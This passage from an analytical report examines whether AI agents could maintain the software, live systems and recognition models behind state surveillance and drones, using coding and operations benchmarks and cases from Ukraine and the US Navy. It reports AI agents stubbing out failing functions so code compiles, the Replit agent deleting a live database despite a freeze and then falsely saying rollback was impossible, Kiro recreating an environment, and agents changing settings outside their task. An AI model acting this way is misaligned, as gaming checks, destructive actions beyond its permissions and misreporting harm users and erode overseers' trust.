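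Across 1,996 such pairs, agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. When success also required all earlier tests to pass, the rate fell from 33.6 to 19.6 percent. In 68 percent of the pairs, the agent's code was already failing earlier tests when the new task began, and only 1.9 percent of those cases ended with all tests passing.

In one example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked on a small program that reads lists of changes to files. It had to make the program accept ordinary text, but it split the text into lines in a way that lost the line endings, so it failed the hidden tests. In the next task, it found its faulty method in the code, reused it and failed for the same reason. The same agent succeeded at that task when it started from the developers' version of the code.

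The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code passed all earlier tests. On tasks that its earlier work had not already solved, the agent did 2.7 points better on its own code than on the developers', a difference that could be due to chance (range −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage comes mainly from failures the agent left unrepaired, rather than from its code being harder to maintain.

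These findings conflict less than they seem to. An agent's code can be more complex than a person's without causing trouble within two changes, and no agent in SWE-Maintain inherited more than two. Half of the projects had 1,744 lines or fewer, so an agent could often read the whole program before changing it. The typical developer's change was 17 lines long. If Lehman was right about complexity, the trouble it causes would build up over hundreds of changes to a program too large to read at once.

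The comparison also favours easier work. Starting from the developers' code, agents solved 54 percent of the next tasks when the agent's earlier code had passed its tests, and 24 percent when it had failed them. Neither explanation fully accounts for one of Pan and colleagues' cases. An agent asked to make a scheduling program run on a newer version of Python corrected only the lines that the task exercised, while the developer fixed the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Developers later added code that relied on the wider fix, and 8 of 10 tests then failed in the agent's version.

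The evidence better supports unrepaired failures than bad structure as the explanation for the damage agents do in their first few changes. Nobody has yet run the paired experiment over a hundred changes to a large program, where bad structure should matter most. How much human work remains depends partly on which cause is responsible. An agent can fix unrepaired failures by running every old test before it finishes and repairing whatever it broke, which the agents in SWE-Maintain could not do because the tests were hidden. Bad structure would require regular rewriting, and it would also make the code harder for people to take back if the agents failed.

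### How small the risk per change has to be

Suppose each change has a probability *p* of introducing a regression that nobody notices, and that changes are independent. The chance that *n* changes all succeed is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Risk per change | 10 changes | 71 changes | 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 3% | practically none |
| 1% | 90% | 49% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 93% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

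If each change has a 1 percent risk of introducing a hidden regression, an agent has only about an even chance of getting through the 71 commits of an average SWE-CI history without one. A 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 changes requires a risk of about 0.01 percent per change, or one hidden regression in roughly 9,500 changes. At SWE-CI's average pace of 71 commits in 233 days, a single project reaches 1,000 changes in nine years. A network of drones and cameras would run many programs at once, so it would reach that number much sooner.

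The agents in SWE-CI were a long way from this. A model with a 25 percent chance of getting through 20 rounds without a regression has a risk of about 6.7 percent per round, and more if it finished in fewer rounds. But that counts only the regressions that the tests detected. The risk that matters here is the chance that a change breaks something multiplied by the chance that the tests miss it, so better tests can make up for an agent that breaks things fairly often. If 5 percent of changes break something and the tests catch 98 percent of the breakages, the risk of an undetected breakage is 0.1 percent per change. Catching 99.8 percent would reduce it to 0.01 percent.

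The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which is generous. Pan and colleagues found that an inherited failure makes the next task harder, so mistakes tend to cluster. The formula also treats every regression as equally bad, though a misaligned button matters far less than a drone that can't land.

A ruler could also make fewer changes. If the software is frozen except for ten urgent corrections a year, even a 1 percent risk of breakage per correction leaves a 90 percent chance of a year without breakage. This would suit a ruler trying to outlast a strike by programmers. It works less well over a decade, as libraries and hardware change and unpatched security holes accumulate.

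### What newer models can do

The models in SWE-CI and SWE-Milestone date from early 2026 or before, which is old in this field. For every company whose models Chen and colleagues tested, newer models scored higher than older ones, and the gains were larger for models released in 2026 than for earlier generations.

The newest comparable results come from *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, a company that develops AI benchmarks. Agents write a program from a description and then extend their own code as new requirements arrive, over 196 checkpoints in 36 projects. The strict score counts a checkpoint only if the agent also solved every earlier checkpoint in the project. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best strict score, at 16 percent (32 checkpoints). It scored 32 percent when only the tests for the current checkpoint counted.

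Claude Opus 4.6, which led SWE-Milestone with 38 percent, has a strict result of 10 percent on the same leaderboard. The SWE-Milestone figure is therefore probably out of date, but the weakness it measured remains. A higher effort setting doesn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 28 checkpoints on a medium setting and 25 on a higher one that cost four times as much, though a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

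The structure of AI-written code has improved unevenly. GPT-6 Astra's code was less repetitive and wasteful than that of the older GPT-5.4, but in all its listed runs, Snorkel AI found more of the complexity concentrated in the most tangled functions. On another benchmark, Senior SWE-bench, Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62 percent of tasks, a 40 percent improvement on its predecessor. When code quality also counts, Snorkel AI lists the best models, including Opus 5, at about 35 percent. The two figures may come from different runs, but they suggest that a senior engineer would send back many of the working solutions.

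METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found evidence of much faster progress. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, many of them in software, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. This "time horizon" has been doubling in months rather than years. However, it measures single tasks, and a 50 percent success rate is far too low for unsupervised maintenance. If an agent had a horizon of 16 hours and a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work in the task, it would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks that take a person about 14 minutes or less. Tests may catch a failure before it becomes a hidden regression, but a long horizon doesn't imply a low risk per change.

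### Eleven days with one engineer supervising

The most impressive practical example so far is the translation of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how AI agents translated about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days in May. This was preventive maintenance, because many of Bun's faults came from memory-handling mistakes that Rust can detect before a program runs. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The agents' work would have cost around $165,000 at list prices.

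Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote a piece of code, and at least two others looked for errors in it, which helps less if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors as the author. Sumner merged the new version once it had passed the entire test suite on six platforms. Claude Code has used it since June, and he reports that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a software developer, inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than any public release, which supports the claim that the new code is in use. The size of the job is hard to dismiss, but Sumner's account isn't neutral, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

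Sumner's supervision mattered at several points. Early on, agents disrupted one another by running commands that set aside or discarded work in their shared copy of the code. When he asked them to make the program compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He noticed and changed the instructions. Before merging, he checked by hand that the tests were really running. One person had taken the place of a small team, but he knew the program best, and a ruler would find him harder to replace than any of the three engineers.

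The job also suited agents unusually well. The old program defined the right behaviour, so the agents never had to decide what Bun ought to do. On one platform the test suite made nearly 1.4 million checks, and because it was written in a third language, it worked on both the old and new versions. Eleven days of translation also can't show how the code will fare after years of further changes by agents. When automatic testing finds faults in Bun's parsers, which interpret code and data files, Claude proposes repairs, but people still review them.

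### Old, untested and classified code

The benchmarks draw on active, popular open-source projects with working test suites. Even so, for 108 of the 300 tasks in SWE-Maintain, the developers' change came with no tests that could tell a correct solution from the old code, and Pan and colleagues had to write their own. Military and police software often lacks the advantages of these projects. An old program that controls a radar, for example, may have hardly any automated tests, and some of its faults may appear only when the real radar is connected.

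Weak tests quickly make hidden regressions likely. If 5 percent of changes break something and the tests catch only half of the breakages, each change has a 2.5 percent chance of introducing a hidden regression. After 28 changes, the program is more likely than not to contain at least one.

Agents can write some of the missing tests. They can run the old program on many inputs, record what it does and check that later versions do the same. This protects existing behaviour, including mistakes, because the record doesn't show which results the designers intended. If the only person who knew has retired, a better coding agent won't recover that knowledge. These tests are also of little use for adaptive work, where the old behaviour is no longer correct.

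Classified code poses a further problem because models have probably never seen it in training. Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that supplies AI training data, found that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7 percent of the tasks in the public part of its SWE-Bench Pro benchmark and 17.8 percent in the private part. The gap is modest evidence that models do worse on code they haven't seen, since the model dates from 2025 and the private tasks may have been harder. Later models might do better by reading unfamiliar code more carefully.

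Secrecy also limits which models a state can use. The state may be unwilling to send its weapons' source code to a foreign company's servers, and the company or its government can withdraw the service. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that US export controls made Fable, the model behind the Bun port, unavailable for a time. A state can avoid both problems by running a model on its own computers. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, solved 24 of Snorkel AI's checkpoints on the strict measure, against 32 for GPT-6 Astra, so the loss of ability would be noticeable but not crippling. The state would then also have to maintain the model and the computers it runs on.

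## AI agents that run and repair live computer systems

Operations work means watching computer systems while they are in use, finding out why they slow down or stop, and getting them working again. A programmer changing software can try the change on a copy and throw it away if it fails, but an operator usually has to work on the live system. Operators often have little time and incomplete evidence (a crashed server may have stopped writing its log), and a wrong action can turn a small fault into an outage. In a coercive system, operators look after the servers that receive camera video, the databases of wanted people and the links that carry commands to drones.

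### IBM's plan for computers that manage themselves

In 2001, IBM warned that software was becoming too complex for people to manage and proposed "autonomic computing" as a solution. In a survey of the field, Huebscher and McCann trace the idea to the autonomic nervous system, which adjusts the pupils and runs digestion without conscious attention. Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), described systems that would manage themselves once administrators gave them high-level objectives. An administrator might specify that camera alerts must reach the police within ten seconds, and the system would work out how to achieve that.

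IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) shows the design as a loop. People still set the objectives, but a manager program monitors a component, analyses what it observes, plans a response and executes it. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge, such as which programs depend on which. The loop then repeats, so the next round of monitoring shows whether the response worked.

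### One fault from alarm to repair

In a hypothetical city camera network, servers look up faces in a central database, and each server can hold up to 50 connections open at once. An overnight update mistakenly lowers that limit to five. Nobody notices until morning, when the streets fill up and the lookups begin to queue.

Fault detection is easy to automate. A monitoring program measures the delay between a camera capturing a face and the alert arriving, and raises an alarm when the delay exceeds ten seconds.

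Diagnosis is harder because the operator has to connect the idle servers and the growing queue with a setting that changed eight hours earlier. The idle servers seem to rule out heavy load, and the database is healthy. One server looks suspicious because it restarted an hour ago, but for an unrelated reason.

The best remedy is to raise the limit to 50, though raising it to 5,000 could overwhelm the database. Restarting the servers would clear the queue but lose the waiting video, and the queue would soon return. Reversing the whole update would restore the limit but also remove a security fix.

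Carrying out the choice takes a single command. The operator must then check that the delay is falling and that the servers are working through the backlog, which may take an hour. If things get worse, the operator rolls back, or returns the system to its earlier state. Rolling back can undo a changed setting but can't recover deleted video.

Ordinary automation can already restart a crashed program, move work from a failed server to a spare, or reverse an update when errors increase sharply. It follows rules that people wrote for faults they expected. Diagnosing an unexpected fault, choosing a remedy and deciding when the problem is over require judgement.

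### Finding the cause and restoring service

Agents could pass some early tests of this work without repairing anything. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIOpsLab, a benchmark with 48 tasks, accepts a repair if every service is up afterwards, while another benchmark, ITBench, accepts one if the alert clears. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program that just keeps restarting things can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems. OpenRCA only requires agents to identify the causes of 335 recorded failures, so it doesn't test repair.

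Four newer benchmarks measure the steps more carefully. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has AI models investigate frozen copies of faulty systems. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives models the records of each incident and requires both a cause and a remedy. The benchmarks by Clark and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues have agents repair live systems.

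| Benchmark by | Incidents | Found the cause (best result) | Restored service (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 754 | 78% | Not tested |
| Qi and colleagues | 302 | 99.7% (faulty service only) | 60.3% (valid remedy chosen) |
| Clark and colleagues | 90 | 72.6% | 78.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | 20 | Not graded | 64.3% |

The gap between identifying a fault's cause and choosing a remedy is widest in the results of Qi and colleagues. In a typical mistake, an agent restarted a service that could not find the others it needed, when the fault lay in the system that looks up their addresses. But a fixed rule that was always given the correct service and fault type also chose a valid remedy only about 60 percent of the time. Part of the difficulty is therefore that this information leaves out details, such as which setting to restore.

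Agents do better when they can act and see the result. In tests by Clark and colleagues, repairs succeeded 68 to 89 percent of the time after a correct diagnosis, and 22 to 62 percent even after a wrong one. Some agents recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual fix without understanding the cause, while others saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. Trial and error is acceptable in a test but would be dangerous when repairing the computers that control armed drones.

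These agents, which used models from early 2026, also tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, even when it was a harmless coincidence like the restarted server in the camera example. They did much worse on hardware faults and when several faults occurred at once. When the researchers made a disk return occasional errors, the agents attributed the problem to the application, and none proposed examining the disk.

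Fu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a chat system, an online shop and a business-management program. Simulated users kept using each system while the agent repaired it. To pass, an agent had to restore normal speed and error rates, leave protected data intact, change only what the task allowed, and make a repair that still worked after the system restarted or the trigger returned.

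The agents were fast, typically taking the first correct action after 3.3 minutes. They carried out every step of the reference solution in 55 percent of the runs, but 41 percent of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the system had recovered, for instance with a backlog or damaged records remaining. In nearly all the others, the agent broke a safety rule. In 38 runs, the agent corrected a connection limit and then raised it too far. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised the average success rate of eight models only from 39 to 44 percent.

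Fu and colleagues chose tasks that target the weaknesses of leading models, so agents probably resolve more than 64 percent of everyday incidents. AI still does worse than people in the available comparison, a 2026 test of database repair called DBA-Bench that Fu and colleagues cite. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of its scenarios, and the best automated system repaired 17.9 percent. *DiagDBench* (November 2026) also reported "persistent performance limitations" among database agents, on 454 test cases drawn from manuals and real incidents.

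Agents with success rates like these are valuable as long as a person can take over when they fail. Suppose a control centre breaks down once every 100 hours on average and a person takes two hours to repair it. If an agent fixes 65 percent of breakdowns in ten minutes and a person repairs the rest, downtime falls by about 60 percent. Without that person, the centre stays down the first time the agent fails, which happens after 286 hours, or 12 days, on average. An agent that fixed 95 percent of breakdowns would keep the centre running for 83 days on average, and one that fixed 99 percent would keep it running for about 14 months. Repeated attempts would lengthen these times, unless a failed attempt made the damage worse.

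### Finding and patching security holes

Operators also have to close security holes before attackers use them. DARPA tested how far AI systems could do this alone in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams examined widely used open-source programs for about 143 hours without human intervention (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models. A patch had to remove the flaw without breaking the program, and the organisers tested it against the attacks that all the teams had found.

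DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68 percent of the total. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. A single system would probably have found and patched fewer. Tasks cost about $152 each on average, and patches took an average of 45 minutes.

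The teams later used their systems on real software and by March 2026 had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. Operators of power, water and similar infrastructure have been slower to use these systems. Theori, the third-placed team, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission.

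A ruler could order a police force to adopt the technology, but the technical problems would remain. Infrastructure operators often run customised equipment on which patches are hard to test. Trail of Bits, which came second, had to build a new system to examine the software inside medical devices, because such software usually comes as machine code, which is harder for AI models to analyse than the source code that programmers write. Cameras and drones run the same kind of embedded software. A state with the source code would not need to analyse machine code but would still have to test each patch on its own devices.

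### Outages that agents caused

An agent with access to a live system can also do damage quickly. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent (Fortune, 2025). A freeze was supposed to prevent any changes to the system, but it did not block the agent's commands. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data.

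Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. He also wrote that users could restore a backup with one click, according to NDTV (2025). The agent had therefore been wrong about whether the data could be recovered. If it had been the only operator, it might have treated the data as lost.

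Amazon disputes that AI was to blame for the outage that drew the most attention in 2026. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its Kiro coding tool make changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a cost calculator for customers was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon said the outage affected one service in parts of mainland China. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes the company as attributing it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

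An earlier Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, supports part of Amazon's explanation. Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers in this outage and a second one did not need the approval normally required from another person. Amazon said Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer in the December case had broader permissions than expected. Both accounts can be true, because the tool chose a destructive action and the access controls allowed it.

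These cases don't show that agents cause more outages than people do, because nobody has published how many changes agents make safely, and human operators delete things too. Cutting staff also seems to cause problems. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts.

### What safeguards can do without a person

Narrow permissions work even when an agent's judgement is bad, because an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it. But some repairs require powerful actions, and someone has to decide in advance which ones to allow. Fu and colleagues gave their agents limited access, yet in 448 failed runs the agent had changed a setting outside the task. Tighter permissions could have prevented some of those changes, but they might also block the right repair for a fault nobody foresaw. A person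 can then grant an exception. If another AI system grants it instead, the ruler is relying on that system's judgement.

Backups make many mistakes reversible, as long as the agent can't delete the backups too. If the system copies a database every hour, a deletion loses at most an hour of new records. Restoring the database doesn't undo anything that has happened outside the computer, such as a drone crash or the arrest of the wrong person.

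Releasing an update in stages limits how far a fault can spread. An agent might update 20 of 2,000 cameras, wait a day and continue only if all 20 are still running. If the update disables them, the network loses 1 percent of its cameras. But because this test only checks whether cameras are running after a day, it would miss an update that makes them misidentify people or a fault that takes two weeks to appear. A central database is harder to protect this way because there may be only one live copy.

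All three safeguards work better against an agent's own mistakes than against other faults. If a security certificate expires overnight, for example, restoring yesterday's software won't help, because that version used the same certificate.

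## Retraining recognition models against an opponent who adapts

Recognition models lose accuracy under distribution shift, when changes in the world make their inputs, or the meaning of those inputs, differ from the pictures they were trained on. Rolling back to the previous version would probably make things worse, because that version was trained on even older pictures. The remedy is retraining, and a state may have to keep retraining its models indefinitely if the people it watches keep changing their behaviour.

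### Why models go out of date

Call the input *x*, such as a frame of drone video, and the correct answer *y*, such as "tank" or "no tank".

Sometimes the inputs change, as when snow falls or an army moves its drones from open fields to a forest. Mathematically, this is a change in P(*x*), the probability of each kind of input. A tank in snow should still be labeled a tank, but the training data contained few such images. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, gave an underwater example in a 2024 Bloomberg report carried by gCaptain. The bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii, so a model that searches for mines has to adapt when its drone moves from one to the other.

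In other cases the inputs look the same but the correct answer changes. This is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the probability of each answer given the input. If one army captures a hundred of the other's trucks, a picture that used to mean "friendly" may now mean "hostile". More video of the trucks won't reveal this by itself, because they look the same as before, so somebody has to supply the new answer.

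An opponent can deliberately cause either change, and will do so in response to the model. A navy can eventually finish adapting to a seabed, because learning to search sand doesn't make the seabed rockier. But soldiers who discover that drones recognise their vehicles have a reason to change how the vehicles look or move, and to change them again once the other side retrains its model on the new appearance. Next month's pictures therefore depend partly on the model in use this month, so no training set is final. The contest may pause when one side would lose more than it gained by changing again, but a new vehicle or sensor can restart it.

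In *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, executives in Ukraine's defence-technology industry said that Russian forces used to take a month or more to counter a Ukrainian innovation, but might now need as little as two or three days. They were describing military technology in general, so the times for recognition models could be different.

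### What a late update costs

Suppose a model starts at 90 percent accuracy and loses 2 percentage points a week, and that each retraining restores it to 90. If engineers retrain it every *T* weeks, its average accuracy is

90 − 2 × (*T* ÷ 2) = 90 − *T* percent.

Retraining every 4 weeks gives an average accuracy of 86 percent, and retraining every 12 weeks gives 78 percent. Without retraining, accuracy falls to 50 percent after 20 weeks, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common. A ruler who needs at least 70 percent accuracy could go 10 weeks without retraining.

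The example assumes that a new model is up to date when it reaches the drones, but in practice its data are already some weeks old. If the delay from collecting the data to installing the model is *d* weeks, the model starts 2*d* points lower, and the average becomes 90 − 2*d* − *T*.

| Retraining interval | Average, no delay | Average, three-week delay | Lowest point, three-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
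| 1 week | 89% | 83% | 82% |
| 4 weeks | 86% | 80% | 76% |
| 12 weeks | 78% | 72% | 60% |

Weekly retraining with a three-week delay does worse than retraining every four weeks with no delay. An army that wants accurate models has to shorten the whole process, because buying more computers for training won't help much if labelling the pictures takes two weeks.

A recognition model's accuracy declines unevenly in real use. It can drop overnight when an opponent changes tactics, or level off because some targets never change.

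### One round of retraining in Ukraine

The retraining cycle has seven steps: collecting data, labelling them, training the model, testing it, approving it, distributing it to devices and monitoring the results. Ukraine's war with Russia shows how much human work each step still takes.

Training data are largely a by-product of fighting. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reported that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones were in the air, collecting many terabytes of footage every day. Much of the footage reaches Delta, the military's system for sharing battlefield information, from which the Defence Ministry draws most of its training data. But data are often scattered across units and databases, and people have to bring them together. Kateryna Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russian forces had found it hard even to save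 much of their drone footage because they had relied heavily on Western servers.

Labelling, or marking what each picture shows, takes much more human work. A developer of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told the same outlet that labelling data, cleaning it and training the model were always the most expensive and time-consuming parts of the job. Walrus also thought good data and labels mattered far more than a good model.

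The ministry's training platform, Avengers Labs, contains five million labelled frames, according to InternetUA's *Міноборони відкрило доступ до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою* (2026). Some news reports mistakenly called the frames videos, which would be far more material. Raw footage is much more plentiful. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, describes plans by the US company Enabled Intelligence to train models on 500,000 hours of video from the war. At 25 frames a second, that would be 45 billion frames, 9,000 times as many as the ministry has labelled. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they wouldn't all need labels, but somebody has to choose which ones to use.

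Keeping a model up to date takes much less labelling than building the archive did. Developers select thousands or tens of thousands of images for one type of target, according to УНІАН's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a summary of a New York Times report from November 2026. If a person needs 30 seconds to label an image, 10,000 images take about 83 hours, about a week's work for two people. At the same rate, five million images would take 21 people a year. A model can speed this up by proposing labels for people to correct, but a model trained on its own unchecked labels may repeat its mistakes.

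Training is mostly automatic once engineers have chosen the data and written the code, and AI systems may eventually do some of that work too. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets. These models run on cheap chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly when conditions change.

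About 30 Ukrainian companies use Avengers Labs. Developers submit their code to the platform, which trains the model without letting them copy the footage, according to Yurii Myronenko, the Defence Ministry's inspector general, in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. Ukraine offered allies access in March 2026, and Britain signed an agreement in August (DroneXL, 2026). *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies can now train models on the platform. The data are free, but companies must give Ukraine's army licences for the software they develop. Ukraine also has an AI Dataroom for defence companies, with a particular focus on stopping Shahed-type attack drones, according to UNITED24 Media.

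Opening the data to dozens of companies makes each team of engineers easier to replace, because another company could train a similar model on the same labels. The platform is harder to replace. УНІАН reports that it runs on a cloud service outside Ukraine, so the people who maintain those servers work in another country.

To test a model, engineers run it on pictures with known answers and count the false alarms and missed targets. A computer can do the counting, but people usually have to provide the answers. The head of one company that used the platform claimed that false signals stayed below 5 percent during training, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*. That figure does not include missed targets, and accuracy may be lower in combat. The ministry says that the system it trained on the archive analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams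 a month and detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time.

Software can prepare the evidence for approving a model for use, but someone has to choose an acceptable error rate, and the right choice depends on whether a mistake wastes a drone or kills a bystander. Ukraine vets the companies that apply to use its platform, and CSIS describes efforts to certify AI modules for military service. Danylo Tsvok, who heads "A1", the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told UNITED24 Media that it was essential for AI to be able to justify the actions it proposes. Such justifications would help human reviewers find bad reasoning behind a good test score, but would be less useful to a ruler who had dismissed the reviewers.

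A device with a good connection can receive new models automatically. A cheap drone that flies only once doesn't need an update, since the factory or workshop can load the new model onto the next batch. For machines that stay in service, the problem isn't fully solved. In its 2025 call to developers, *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems*, UxSAI complained that computer vision "rarely performs as intended" and listed obtaining training data and sending models over the air among its difficulties.

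Monitoring restarts the cycle. Software can detect that new pictures differ from the training data, or that the model's confidence scores have fallen. It can't establish that the answers are wrong without outside evidence, such as a person's check or the result of a strike. In Ukraine, engineers get much of this evidence by working close to the soldiers. CSIS describes workshops near the front and mobile drone-repair vans, where company engineers watch how their systems perform and refine them.

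It is harder to establish how often Ukraine completes the whole cycle. The ministry says it constantly adds new data to its archive, but this doesn't mean the drones at the front have updated models.

### Updates in days instead of months

The clearest figures for update times come from Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), a US Navy programme that maintains the models underwater drones use to recognise mines. Verdict reports that the Navy and DIU started working together in 2022 because they were concerned that the models were inaccurate and slow to adapt. DIU chose five companies to supply the tools for tracking, changing and redeploying the models.

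The Navy tried the new tools at an exercise in autumn 2023. The tools cut the time for a model update by 97 percent, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps major leading the project, gave Bloomberg a similar figure for deployment, less than a week. Part of the saving came from sending models to the drones remotely when they surfaced, so crews no longer had to take the drones out of the sea.

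Domino Data Lab, the main contractor, has published less consistent numbers. In June 2024, it said that its platform had shortened retraining "from months to weeks" (Domino Data Lab, 2024). In a later article, it claimed to have cut retraining from 12 months to 6 days and deployment from 6 months to 6 days. The process may have improved in between, or the company may have timed different things. If deployment follows retraining, the two would take 12 days in total.

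Even a 12-day delay would be a big improvement. In the example above, a model that arrived 26 weeks after its data were collected would start at 38 percent accuracy, while one that arrived after 12 days would start at about 87 percent. These accuracies are only illustrations, because the published figures measure speed, not how many mines the updated models found.

Much of the labour saved was in operations. Sailors used to go through the drones' footage to tell fish traps from explosives, and the models now do most of that work. Campbell said that missions needed 10 fewer sailors and took two days less, though sailors still reviewed the images the drones sent back. Maintenance has needed more money as the project has grown. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported an award to continue the work and extend it beyond mines. A year later the Navy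 gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million, according to Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026). The platform lets the Navy monitor its models, identify failures and send out corrections. Domino's chief operating officer said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week rather than a year. This was a supplier's claim about its own product, and the Navy had not commented.

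Mines are also easier to keep up with than soldiers, because a mine already on the seabed stays as it is, whereas troops can change their tactics between one flight and the next. Suppose an opponent needs 30 days to find a way around each new model, and the army then needs six days to field the next one. The army's model works well for 30 days out of every 36, or 83 percent of the time. If the opponent needs only three days and the army still needs six, the model works well for three days out of every nine, or a third of the time.

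These numbers combine an American update time with the speed of adaptation reported in Ukraine, so they aren't a forecast for any real army. But they show why automating the cycle may not free a ruler from depending on the people who run it. If the opponent also uses AI to adapt faster, both sides have to speed up to avoid falling behind.

### How much the drones do alone

A drone with an up-to-date model still depends on people. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. Drones with simpler machine-learning functions needed people to identify targets, or to modify and train the models for new or complex environments. The institute also reported that Ukraine was short of computing power and professionals with AI experience.

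CSIS reached a similar conclusion from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. AI helped with particular functions, such as recognising a target or steering towards it, but drones generally did not find, choose and attack targets by themselves.

The technology has advanced since these assessments. By November 2026, both sides had used a small number of fully autonomous attack drones, according to УНІАН's summary of the New York Times report. Most AI drones still required a pilot to confirm the target. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister who oversaw Avengers Labs, has created an investment fund that aims to bring fully autonomous weapons to the battlefield in 2027.

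Operators have become easier to replace even where the drones still need them. CSIS reports that people can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while flying used to require much longer training. A ruler could train new operators within a day, but he could not train a machine-learning engineer that quickly. As the drones improve, he therefore depends less on the people who fly them and more on the people who keep their models accurate.

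### Whether a police force would face the same problem

Some of this technology may also be used against civilians. The Record reports that British authorities expect to use the first product of their agreement with Ukraine at a defence site, "to protect bases from protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". They said it could later protect airports, prisons and railways. One of the companies in the early projects makes fibre-optic sensors, so this doesn't necessarily mean that models trained on tanks will be used to watch protesters.

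A police force has some advantages over an army. Most civilians have no engineers studying the cameras and no commander who can order everyone to change their behaviour at once, so they may adapt more slowly than soldiers. The state also holds named passport and driving-licence photographs. Officials did much of the labelling needed to match faces to names when they issued these documents, and each renewal supplies a newer picture. Faces change slowly with age, so a face-matching model could remain useful for a long time without retraining.

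Recognising a dangerous crowd is much harder. A city might see only three large protests in a year, so its police would have three days of relevant video, perhaps all from the same season and square. An army in a long war gets new examples every hour. Data from other cities would help, but their streets, clothes and customs may differ.

The labels are also open to dispute. Two soldiers will usually agree that a clear picture of a tank shows a tank, but two police officers may disagree about whether a man running through a crowd is attacking someone or fleeing, and a court may later decide that both were wrong. A ruler can settle the matter by decree, but decrees change too. If he bans a flag on Monday, the correct label for a picture of people marching with it changes from "lawful march" to "crime". The state has itself changed P(*y* | *x*), and people have to turn the new rule into new labels.

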